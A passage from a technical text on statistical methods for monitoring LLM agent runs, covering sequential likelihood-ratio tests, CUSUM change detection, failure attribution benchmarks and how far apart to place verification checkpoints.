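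To account for dependence between scores, the test can compute each score's likelihood ratio conditional on the scores before it. If the verifier has just flagged three steps in a row, a fourth flag may be nearly as probable in a sound run as in a bad one, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. Multiplying these conditional ratios gives the correct likelihood ratio for the whole series, however strongly the scores depend on one another.

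### Evidence that can be checked at any time

As long as a run is sound, a likelihood ratio built this way is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next check equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In the example with independent checks, each check on a sound run multiplies the ratio by 10 with probability 0.02 and by about 0.816 with probability 0.98, so the average multiplier is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

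*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that the gambler ever makes a large gain. If a martingale starts at 1 and never goes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/a is at most a. Suppose the gambler starts with one coin and plans to quit on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the expected holding can't rise above one coin, and the chance of ending with 20 is at most 1 in 20.

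An operator who stops a run when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 will therefore stop at most 5% of sound runs, no matter how long the runs are or how often the operator checks the ratio. An *e-process* is any running measure of evidence that never goes negative and never exceeds a martingale of this kind, so it has the same guarantee. The likelihood ratio is an e-process, and on bad runs its logarithm grows at least as fast, on average, as that of any other e-process.

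The guarantee is valuable because even a low error rate per step can make a false alarm likely over a long run. If flags are independent, a verifier that flags 2% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 98% of sound 200-step runs, so an operator who stopped at the first flag would rarely finish a long task.

Unlike the SPRT, this rule has no lower threshold, so the test can keep running until the agent finishes. It also sets no limit on misses.

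### Learning the ratio from past runs

Ville's inequality requires the true likelihood ratio, but nobody knows the true distribution of a language model's scores. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio from past runs. It needs only the verifier's scores after each step and a label for whether the final answer was right, so nobody has to label individual steps.

They split the labelled runs in half and use one half to train a simple classifier for each step number. Each classifier predicts from the scores so far whether the run will succeed, and Bayes' rule converts this prediction into an estimated likelihood ratio. For example, suppose 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance. The odds of failure were 2 to 3 at the start and are now 4 to 1, which is six times higher, so the estimated ratio is 6.

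An estimated ratio isn't an exact martingale, so a threshold of 1/a may give too many false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the other half of the data. They record the highest ratio each successful run reached and choose a threshold that few of those peaks exceed, with a margin for the limited sample. The resulting limit on false alarms holds even if the classifiers are poor, provided future runs resemble the labelled ones, but poor classifiers will miss more bad runs.

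Strict limits need a lot of data. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs in the half of the data used to set the threshold, and a 1% limit requires 765. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled runs were usually enough, while 100 gave noisier results.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets and three agents. Two agents used tools to answer mathematical, medical and general-knowledge questions, with a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, as the verifier that estimated their chance of success after each tool call. The third agent was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, mostly on mathematics, with a specialised scoring model as the verifier. None of the verifiers was strong. Given one successful and one failed run, they would score the successful one higher 59%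 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the results with a 40% limit on false alarms were as follows:

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores: stop if the score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
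| Raw scores with a threshold set from past runs | 36% | 12% |

The raw scores broke the limit by a wide margin. Calibrating them, so that runs given a 30% chance of success succeed 30% of the time, doesn't control false alarms. Suppose the verifier correctly gives 9,900 of 10,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance. About 50 runs succeed in each group, so stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of all the successful runs.

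A 31% false alarm rate is too high for many uses. Stopping about three in ten successful runs could be acceptable for a quick question that the agent can retry, but not for a repair that has already taken hours.

### What early stopping saves

On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator let the agent keep 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of its tokens. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. E-valuator was clearly better than those methods, but only slightly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would have kept about 84% of the accuracy with about 84% of the tokens. On its best dataset, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, or 11% fewer tokens per correct answer.

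Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the agent's first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the first step matters a great deal. It could also mean that the verifier was partly detecting hard problems, in which case the test was predicting failures before any error had occurred.

These savings are in the agent's tokens, not in checks, because E-valuator scores every step until it raises an alarm or the run ends. If each check takes as much work as four agent steps, as in the running example, then checking each of the first 100 steps is equivalent to running 400 agent steps. Stopping a 200-step run at that point saves only 100 agent steps. The method is worthwhile when scoring takes little compute compared with the agent's own work.

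The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs almost no compute to produce its scores. It applies seven simple rules to the log, covering events such as tool errors, repeated failed actions and editing activity. An automatic search built these rules from 180 past runs of a coding agent. After each step, the monitor checks whether any rule matches and uses the result to update a running bet that the run will fail.

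The designers accounted for the rules' tendency to keep matching once a run looks troubled. In most successful runs, the rules matched at no more than 68% of steps, so the bet grows only if they match much more often than that. With the paper's settings, a match multiplies the bet by 1.07, while a step without a match multiplies it by 0.77. The test stops the run when the bet reaches 100, which takes 73 steps even if the rules match at every step.

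On 120 new software repair tasks, the test stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. It cut token use by 34% overall and by 24% per solved task. The agent was a small model that solved only 18% of the tasks, and the test would save less with a stronger agent because fewer runs would fail. With only 22 successful runs, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

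Adding up evidence may not always be worth the trouble. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a much simpler rule that raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold set from past runs. On MATH problems, E-valuator caught somewhat more of the wrong solutions, but the simple rule caught them earlier, about halfway through. On two collections of harmful text and conversations, each method detected more in one collection, and the simple rule was again earlier. When the false alarm limit was 5% or 10%, the version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded it on one of the two models tested.

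These results conflict with the HotpotQA table, where a similar simple rule found less than half as many failures as E-valuator. The studies used different agents and verifiers, and the better method probably depends on whether a bad run produces one very low score or a long series of slightly low ones. Both methods use the same labelled data, so an operator can try both. The simple rule can also limit misses instead of false alarms, but it then raises more false alarms.

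### A test for ending debates

Morandi used the full SPRT, with both thresholds, to decide when to stop a multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, criticise each other's answers and try again. Most debate systems fix the number of rounds. In Morandi's system, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated for up to eight rounds. After each round, another copy of Claude scored their agreement, and Morandi applied the test to these scores to assess whether the models had converged on a correct answer.

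On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, debates ended after 1.01 rounds on average. They used about 4 model calls per question, compared with 15 for a fixed five rounds. Accuracy was 97% rather than 99%, a difference that could be due to chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 99.5% of debates ran to the limit and used 32 calls each. The models agreed as strongly on wrong options as on right ones, so the scores contained almost no evidence and the total almost never reached a threshold.

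A trial on 40 questions had shown that the scores were uninformative before the main experiment began. An operator can run a similar check for agent runs by comparing the verifier's scores on past successes and failures. If the scores look alike, no stopping rule based on them will help.

The debates did not measurably improve accuracy. A single round of voting with three calls was right 99.0% of the time on GSM8K and 94.4% on MMLU, as good as five rounds of debate. The arithmetic result shows that the test can cut wasted compute, but skipping the debate would have saved more.

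### Clearing a run too early

The SPRT's lower threshold saves checks on sound runs, but it has a serious flaw for agents. Wald's test assumes that the answer, such as which projectile is better, is fixed from the start. But an agent run that is sound at step 15 can go wrong at step 16.

Suppose an operator starts checking every step of the 200-step running example, and the first 15 checks pass. The SPRT then clears the run, and checking ends with 185 steps left. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in those remaining steps is 84%. Spacing the checks ten steps apart delays clearance until step 150, but the chance of a later error is still 39%.

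The flaw does less harm if most errors come early. The median fault that Wang and colleagues found did come early, but in a 200-step run it would still fall at about step 36. A test that cleared the run at step 15 would therefore miss at least half of such faults.

Removing the lower threshold keeps the checks going, but a long series of passes can still delay detection of a later failure. After 100 passes, the total in the example is −20.3. If the run then goes bad, the total rises by only 0.298 per check on average, so it needs about 78 more checks to reach the upper threshold, compared with about 12 if it started from zero. This delay should be smaller with E-valuator, because some of the failed runs it learns from also looked sound at first, so its classifiers can learn that early passes are weak evidence of success.

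A more direct solution is to stop old passes from offsetting new flags. CUSUM, which *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies to agents, does this by never letting the total fall below zero.

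## Detecting the step where a run goes wrong

*Change detection* assumes that a run is sound until some unknown step and bad from then on. The operator wants an alarm soon after that step and few alarms before it. Walter Shewhart's control chart, an early solution used in factories, raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits, much like the simple rule that Schirmer and colleagues tested. The chart ignores earlier measurements, so it can be slow to detect a small change. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed keeping a cumulative sum instead, a method now known as CUSUM.

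### How CUSUM works

CUSUM keeps a running total, S, that starts at zero. Each check adds its log-likelihood ratio to the total, and a total that would fall below zero goes back to zero:

S = max(0, S + log-likelihood ratio)

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. Take the verifier from the sequential tests above, which flags 2% of the steps in a sound run and 20% of those in a bad one. A flag adds 2.303 and a pass subtracts 0.203. Suppose the threshold is 4.6, a likelihood ratio of about 100, and the first seven checks go as follows:

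| Check | Result | S after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0 |
| 2 | pass | 0 |
| 3 | flag | 2.303 |
| 4 | pass | 2.100 |
| 5 | pass | 1.897 |
| 6 | flag | 4.200 |
| 7 | flag | 6.503 |

The alarm comes at the seventh check. CUSUM also estimates when the error occurred. S always equals the largest total possible if we choose, in hindsight, which check to start adding from. The best starting point is the check after S was last at zero, which here is the third. The observed results are more probable if the error occurred there than at any other point.

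The third check is only a best guess for where the run went wrong. If the run has gone bad and all seven checks were equally likely beforehand to be the first bad one, there is a 35% chance that it first went bad at the third check. There is a 52% chance that it was already bad by the second, because this verifier passes 80% of bad steps. An operator who rolled back to just before the third check would therefore keep the error about half the time.

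### Delay and false alarms

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians measure how long that takes on average. With the threshold at 4.6, the average is about 1,350 checks on a sound run. If the operator checked every step, about one in seven sound 200-step runs would still trigger an alarm. When a run goes bad, the alarm takes about 15 checks on average, even after a long series of passes, because the total never falls below zero.

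Raising the threshold by 2.303 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds about eight checks to the delay. The added delay depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average amount that a check adds to the total once the run is bad, here 0.298. As false alarms become rarer, the delay grows like ln(γ)/D, where γ is the average number of checks before a false alarm, so a verifier with twice the D roughly halves the delay.

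*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes how this became a theory of the best possible rule. Gary Lorden judged each rule by its worst average delay over every possible onset and series of earlier results. He proved that CUSUM comes close to the smallest such delay when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. The worst case for CUSUM is an error that happens while S is at zero, because any higher total is already closer to the alarm threshold.

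The formula ln(γ)/D describes how the delay grows and isn't a strict minimum. In the example, it gives 24 checks, while the actual average is 15.

These theorems assume that scores are independent and that the operator knows their distribution before and after the error. Dependence can make false alarms much more frequent here, because two flags in a row are enough to raise the alarm. If the verifier repeats half of its mistaken flags on the next step, false alarms occur about once every 100 checks instead of once every 1,350.

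CUSUM can also detect an error only once the scores change, which may be well after the error occurs. In the failed Terminal-Bench runs described earlier, a verifier that relied on visible signs would typically have placed the decisive error about nine steps too late.

### Skipping checks while the run looks sound

Plain CUSUM checks every step, which in the running example takes as much work as 800 agent steps. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) introduced a way to skip some of the checks when the operator knows how often errors happen.

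The method tracks the probability p that the run has already gone bad. The operator raises an alarm when p passes an upper threshold and checks a step only when p is at or above a lower one. Between checks, p rises because an error could have happened in any unchecked step. At the running example's error rate of 1%, each unchecked step raises p by 1% of 1 − p, the probability that the run is still sound.

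Suppose the lower threshold is 10%. The operator skips the first 11 steps and checks the twelfth. A flag raises p to 56%, so checking continues. A pass lowers p only to 9.5%, so the operator can skip only one step before the next check. If the verifier caught 90% of bad steps instead of 20%, a pass would lower p to 1.3% and the operator could skip ten. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012) report in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* that this method performs substantially better than using coin tosses to decide which observations to skip.

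Banerjee and Veeravalli adapted CUSUM for the common case where the error rate is unknown. Their version, DE-CuSum, lets the total fall below zero and skips checks while it is negative. Each skipped step adds a fixed amount, μ, and checking resumes when the total returns to zero. Stronger evidence that the run is sound pushes the total lower, which makes the gap between checks longer.

With μ set at 0.068 and the total at zero, a pass lowers the total to −0.203, and the operator leaves the next three steps unchecked. A flag from zero would instead raise it to 2.303, and the operator would check every step until the total fell below zero or reached 4.6. The table compares this method with two alternatives that use the same verifier and threshold. The delays assume the error happens when the total is at zero.

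| Rule | Share of sound steps checked | Average delay | Average steps before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, every step | 100% | 15 steps | 1,350 |
| CUSUM, random steps | 30% | 51 steps | 4,500 |
| DE-CuSum | 30% | 29 steps | 4,500 |

If an error occurs in a gap between checks, DE-CuSum can take up to three more steps to detect it. For the same number of checks, DE-CuSum detects errors much sooner than random checking, because it concentrates checks where there is already some suspicion. In a 200-step run with no errors, it would use about 60 checks, equivalent to 240 agent steps. This is far less than the 800 needed to check every step, but more than the 200 steps of the task itself.

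Banerjee and Veeravalli approximate the share of sound steps checked as μ/(μ + D₀), where D₀ is the average amount that a check subtracts in a sound run. The operator can use this formula to choose μ. Here D₀ is 0.153, so the formula gives 31%. They also proved that, for a given μ, the extra delay stays below a fixed limit no matter how rare the operator makes false alarms. In simulations with normally distributed scores, checking half the observations added little delay, while checking a quarter added about six time steps.

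The gaps between checks need a limit when the verifier is very reliable. If it caught 90% of bad steps, a single passed check would take the total to −2.28, and the next 34 steps would go unchecked. Banerjee and Veeravalli therefore allow a floor on the total. Without a floor, the worst-case delay is infinite by Lorden's measure. With a floor of −0.68, no gap in this example would be longer than ten steps.

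DE-CuSum relies on the same assumptions as CUSUM. It also does not use information about what the agent is about to do, so it could skip an irreversible action. The theory assumes that skipped observations are lost, which is too pessimistic for agents because their logs usually remain. After a flag, the operator can score the skipped steps, which should give a better estimate of when the error happened.

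### Detecting when a hallucination starts

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied change detection within a single answer, treating the first token of a hallucination (a passage the model made up) as the change point. The test data were 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained hallucinations marked by human annotators. For each token, the detector received 33 measurements, including the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

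Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 from these measurements. With one false alarm per 100 sound tokens, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detector, a small neural network whose scores went into a CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens and caught 24% of the hallucinations. Using the network's scores without the CUSUM raised the share caught to 30%, with a delay of 13.4 tokens. The average delay was 56 to 66 tokens when each miss was counted as a delay lasting until the end of the text.

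The delay of 11.5 tokens is about as long as the average hallucination, which lasted about 11 tokens, so many hallucinations would have ended before the alarm. The texts were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per sound text on average. A stricter limit on false alarms would generally lengthen the delay.

Most of the improvement over a simple detector came from better scores. Detection took 30.8 tokens with a linear model that judged each token separately. Replacing it with a nonlinear model cut this by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. Itkin also attributes most of the remaining gap to the scores, which captured less than a quarter of the estimated information in the measurements. Recalibrating the scores could not help, and adding more measurements did not help either. An operator who already uses CUSUM would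 probably gain more from a better verifier than from a more elaborate way of adding up its results.

### Detecting when the model has settled on an answer

CUSUM can also show when further work is unnecessary. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prompted models for an answer after each reasoning step and measured the answer's *entropy*, which is high when the model's probability is spread over many possible words and low when it is concentrated on a few. Entropy tended to stay high for a while and then drop sharply. The researchers used CUSUM to detect the drop and stop the reasoning there.

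This early-stopping method gave 63.1% accuracy with 11.1% fewer tokens across three small models and a set of mathematics and science problems. Two earlier methods reached 59.8% and 58.7%. The drop came about a third of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and just after the middle on hard ones.

A drop in entropy shows that the model has settled on an answer, which may be wrong. Accuracy rose from below 20% before the drop to above 60% after it, so a monitor that treated low entropy as a sign of correct work would still accept many errors.

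### How early a failing run looks different

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well monitors could predict failure from the first part of an agent's log. Each monitor's score was how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 660 runs from tau-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a user, no monitor reached 0.7 even with the complete log.

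Results looked better on 376 software repair runs. A model that used only the size of the first quarter of each log scored 0.79. Adding information about how the steps depended on one another made no measurable difference. But failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter, and the length of the whole run can be inferred from the size of its first quarter. A monitor could not use this clue during a live run, because it would have no way to tell when a quarter of the run had passed.

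Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests monitoring a deployed system across many interactions, where a change might come from a model update, a new tool or a different group of users. An agent operator could do this by running a CUSUM on the results of successive runs. An alarm would be a reason to remeasure the per-step error rate, since the old figure may no longer apply. Xie warns that successive interactions also depend on one another, so the baseline should be what is normal given the history so far.

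### Finding the faulty step after a failure

After a run fails, the operator can search the whole log for the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts as the cause. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

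Three experts spent 84 hours in total marking the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments and settled those by discussion. Nobody reran the systems with the mistakes corrected, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model, mostly GPT-4o, to find the error:

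- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names the step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most accurately, at 53.5%. Going step by step was the most accurate way to identify the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over two kinds of system and over trials with and without the correct answer to the task. On the shorter logs, of at most ten steps, random guessing found the right step 19% of the time, better than several of the methods. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

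On the longer logs, reading everything at once used about 17,000 tokens per failure, binary search 35,000 and the step-by-step method 88,000. A combined method read everything at once to pick the agent at fault, then searched that agent's actions step by step. It found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone, but used 149,000 tokens.

Binary search should work much better when a verifier can test the state of the work. If the operator has saved the state after every step, and the work stays wrong after the first error, a perfect verifier can locate that error in a 200-step run with eight checks. Each check shows whether the work was still right at the midpoint of the remaining steps. But one wrong check sends the search into the wrong half. If each check is independently right 90% of the time, all eight are right in only 43% of searches.

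### Current results

Newer models are much better at finding the decisive step, though still unreliable. In CatchBench, GPT-5.5 found it in 45% of 126 failed runs from the shorter Who&When logs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated trials. The failed runs averaged only about nine steps, and random guessing scored 12%.

Removing irrelevant steps from the log before the model reads it also helps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that does this while keeping enough context to tell an original error from its consequences. With the filter, the best method identified the exact step where the run went wrong in 50% of failures, 8 percentage points more than without it, and the right agent in 72%. GPT-5's accuracy at identifying the exact step rose by nearly 14 percentage points.

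Specialised methods can avoid most of the expense of a large model. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step's text into numbers, and a much smaller network then looks for the step where the run changes. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only the words and short strings of characters in each step. It learns from labelled failures to rank the faulty step above the others in the same run.

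RecordRoute found the exact step where the run went wrong in 90.9% of 6,257 failures from Who&When Pro, a dataset of deliberately inserted errors. On TraceElephant, which contains 218 naturally occurring failures, it found the step in only 27.1%, though that was still better than StepFinder's 11.0%. Duan and colleagues compared RecordRoute with three older open language models but not with the strongest current ones, which might do better on natural failures.

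Log length explains part of the difference between the two datasets, since logs averaged about 6 entries in Who&When Pro and 27 in TraceElephant. Inserted errors may also be easier to find because the editing leaves traces. When CatchBench planted errors in real logs, a simple rule found every error of one kind from a side effect of the editing. The paper does not count those results as evidence about monitors. To learn how well a method will work, an operator should therefore test it on natural failures in runs of realistic length.

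Finding the exact step matters less for repairing a run than these scores suggest. On the longer Who&When logs, the all-at-once method identified the exact step only about 4% of the time but came within five steps of it 43% of the time. Guessing too late is worse than guessing too early, because restarting even one step after the error keeps it in the run, while restarting five steps before it wastes five steps of work.

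Checks made during a run can narrow the later search for the faulty step. If a reliable verifier accepted the work at step 60 and rejected it at step 80, the error lies in steps 61 to 80. The operator can return to step 60 without knowing which of those steps was wrong.

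## How far apart to place checkpoints

Placing checkpoints close together limits the work lost to an error but requires many checks. An operator who knows how much work a check takes and the per-step error rate can calculate the spacing that takes the least work overall.

### The cost of checking every k steps

Suppose a verifier checks the run every k steps. Each check takes as much work as c of the agent's steps, and each step goes wrong with probability e. One attempt at a segment then takes k + c steps of work. It passes only if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − e)ᵏ, so the agent needs 1/(1 − e)ᵏ attempts on average. A task of n steps has n/k segments, which makes the expected total

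T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)⁻ᵏ

Zhao and colleagues prove this formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (October 2026). It assumes that k divides n, that errors are independent and that the check is perfect. In the running example, n is 200, c is 4 and e is 1%, which gives these averages:

| Steps between checks | Checks | Steps redone | Total work, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 2 | 1,010 |
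| 5 | 42 | 10 | 379 |
| 10 | 22 | 21 | 310 |
| 20 | 12 | 45 | 293 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 99 | 329 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 346 | 568 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 1,293 | 1,523 |

Checking every 20 steps takes less than a third as much work as checking every step, and less than a fifth as much as checking only at the end.

Wider spacing reduces the number of checks only up to about 100 steps. Beyond that, so many attempts fail that the run needs more checks. An operator who only cares about the number of checks, perhaps because a person makes them, would do best with two segments of 100 steps. That plan averages about 5.5 checks on this task, the fewest of any evenly spaced plan with rollback.

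### The square-root rule

A simple approximation shows where the best interval comes from. Checks add c/k steps of work for each useful step. A segment fails with probability of about ek and then wastes k steps, which adds about ek for each useful step. Widening the interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, but their product is always ce. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best interval is

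k ≈ √(c/e)

In the running example this is √(4/0.01), or 20 steps.

The exact optimum is k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − e). Here, that is 18 steps. Dividing the task into eleven segments of 18 or 19 steps would lower the total from 293.4 to 292.9, which is too little to matter. The approximation gets worse when c is large and errors are frequent.

The square root makes the interval grow slowly as agents improve. An agent that makes one-hundredth as many errors should go ten times as long between checks. With one error in 10,000 steps, the rule gives an interval of 200 steps, so a single check at the end would be the right plan for this task.

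The rule comes from large computers, where a scientific simulation can run for days and a crash destroys all work since the last save. J. W. Young worked out in 1974 how often such a program should save its state, and J. T. Daly refined the answer in 2006. Their basic formula sets the time between saves at √(2CM), where C is the time a save takes and M is the average time between crashes.

Since M corresponds to 1/e, this is the same rule with an extra factor of √2. Zhao and colleagues explain that the factor arises because a crash stops the program at once and so loses half an interval of work on average, while an agent's error stays hidden until the next check and loses the whole segment. If errors in the running example were detected immediately, saves that each take four steps of work could be 28 steps apart.

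### How much a wrong interval costs

The table shows that total work changes fairly little near the best interval. If the true error rate is 1%, an operator who believed it was 0.25% would check every 40 steps and do 12% more work than necessary. One who believed it was 4% would check every 10 steps and do 6% more. Moderate mistakes about the error rate therefore add little work, and it is safer to check too often than too rarely.

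Large errors in the estimated error rate matter more. If the estimate were 33 times too low, matching the overestimate of OpenAI's time horizon that Naam reported, the interval would be about 115 steps. Even with two segments of 100 steps, the run would take nearly twice as much work as it needed.

The formula is still useful when the error rate varies. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the rate always stays between two limits, whatever has happened earlier in the run, the expected work lies between the values of T(k) at those limits. The errors don't have to be independent. If the rate in the running example varied between 0.5% and 2%, the expected work with a check every 20 steps would be between 265 and 359 steps.

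The best interval also depends on how hard the task is. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, the exact formula gives about 43 steps for the easy ones and 13 for the hard ones.

### What belongs in the price of a check

The square-root rule assumes that a check uses the same amount of the monitoring budget however long the segment is. That may be nearly true of a program that tests only the final state, but a model that reads the agent's log has more to read when the segment is longer. If the amount used were exactly proportional to length, wider spacing would save nothing on checks, and the verifier should check every step.

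Many checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a check takes one step of work plus 0.15 for each step it covers, so that checking 20 steps still takes four. Checking less often saves only the fixed part of this work, so the best interval falls from 18 steps to about 9, and the total falls from 293 steps to about 276.

Saving the files and the agent's context adds to that fixed part. Restoring them hardly affects the spacing, because the expected number of rollbacks is similar across sensible intervals. If restoring took ten steps per rollback, it would add 21 steps to the total with 10-step segments, 22 with 20-step segments and 25 with 40-step segments.

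If the agent keeps working while it waits for the verifier and the verdict arrives ten steps late, each rejection wastes ten more steps. With 20-step segments, that adds about 22 wasted steps over the whole run. Waiting for every verdict would avoid this waste but delay the run at every checkpoint.

### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on their 16-step arithmetic chains. At each step, GPT-6 Astra multiplied a number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The researchers fixed their predictions before measuring the results on new chains. A program checked each segment without error, and they assigned three different values to the amount of budget each check used.

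| Price of a check | Best interval tested | Square-root rule | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 4 steps | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 calls | 8 steps | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 16 calls | 16 steps | 18.1 | 11.6 |

The best tested interval matched the prediction for every number of calls per checkpoint. The last row is a weak test, because the exact optimum of 11.6 steps doesn't fit evenly into a 16-step chain and the predicted totals for intervals of 8 and 16 steps differ by less than half a percent. The other predictions give better support. With four-step segments and one call per checkpoint, the researchers predicted a total of 24.4 calls and measured 24.2. They predicted 2.23 attempts per 16-step segment and measured 2.08.

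A further experiment tested whether the theory could be used to choose a good policy in advance. The target was a success rate of at least 90%. Each check counted as 0.874 model calls, based on the tokens the model used for a yes-or-no check. The decision rule produced a policy of checking every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and used 25.2 calls on average, exactly as predicted. Of the tested policies that met the target, it used the fewest calls. In a separate set of 100 chains without checks, only 51 were correct.

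These are good results for the formula, but the task suits it unusually well. Every step has one right answer, nothing outside the chain changes, and rolling back is trivial. To make the check possible, a program also combined the steps of each segment into a single equation, and the researchers did not count that work. No such equation exists for a software repair. Real verifiers also make mistakes. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), agents checking their own finished work passed many wrong results. Zhao and colleagues have a separate formula for checks that make mistakes.

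The same researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. It solved 65 chains when it did all 16 problems in one call. It solved all 70 when it did one problem per call and a further call accepted or rejected each answer, but this took 3,217 input tokens per chain instead of 1,311. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. A strong model may handle in one call what an operator considers many steps, and the extra tokens used by dividing the work just to create places for checks can outweigh the benefit.

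### When another attempt doesn't help

Under T(k), every attempt at a segment has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. In the running example, a 20-step segment fails 18% of the time, so three failures in a row from the same checkpoint should happen in only 0.6% of segments. After three such failures, the operator should suspect a fault that another attempt won't fix.

Such faults may be common, judging by the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. If one segment in five were impossible to complete from its starting point, the average pass rate would be close to the example's, but the agent would retry such a segment forever. An operator needs a limit on retries, after which the run returns to an earlier checkpoint or is handed to a person.

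Two recent systems are designed to make the agent's next attempt different. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, then gives the agent a memory of what it tried before. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses a reviewing model to diagnose the problem and choose a checkpoint. The reviewer has access to the number of failed restarts from each checkpoint. This second system removes the failed attempt from the context but keeps a short account of why it failed.

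The reviewer can also let the run continue but mark it urgent, which brings the next review forward. The agent can also request a review, but scheduled reviews are still necessary because an agent often doesn't notice that it is stuck.

### When steps differ

A fixed interval makes less sense when some steps are riskier than others. Factories have long had this problem, because a production line may include both simple assembly and delicate machining. According to *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), G. F. Lindsay and A. B. Bishop treated the placement of inspections as a dynamic program in 1964, minimizing the cost of inspections plus the penalties for undetected defects. T. Raz surveyed later versions in 1986, including ones with several inspection stations and varying costs.

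*Dynamic programming* solves a long problem by working backwards from its end. For an agent run with rollback, let V(i) be the least expected work needed to finish from an accepted checkpoint after step i. At the end of the task, V(n) = 0. For every earlier step,

V(i) = the minimum over j of [(j − i + c)/P(i, j) + V(j)]

where j is the next checkpoint and P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps between i and j go right. The first part is the expected work on the next segment, and the second is the work that remains after it. A computer calculates V for the last step but one, then the step before that, and so on to the start. A 200-step task has 20,100 possible segments, so this takes almost no time. The price c can also differ between steps. If a test suite can run only when a module is complete, the operator can give the check a prohibitive price everywhere else.

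Uneven spacing often saves little work. Suppose the first 100 steps in the running example have an error rate of 0.2% and the last 100 have a rate of 1.8%. Checking every 20 steps would take about 298 steps of work. Spacing the checks 50 steps apart in the first half and 12 or 13 in the second would take 285, only 4% less. Total work changes slowly enough with the interval that 20 steps is tolerable in both halves.

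Because of that flatness, the operator can also put checkpoints where they are useful for other reasons. If the running example included an irreversible deletion at step 33, two segments of 16 steps followed by nine of 18 or 19 would put a checkpoint just before it. There the verifier should examine the proposed deletion as well as the work so far. The expected total for this schedule would be 293.1 steps, no more than with checks every 20 steps.

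### Scheduling a person's checks

Zhou and colleagues built a dynamic program for runs that a user supervises. It minimizes the total time until the task is done correctly, including the time the user spends waiting for the agent. When a confirmation reveals a problem, the user inspects the steps since the last confirmed one, and the agent redoes the work only from the first mistake, whereas the plans above discard the whole segment.

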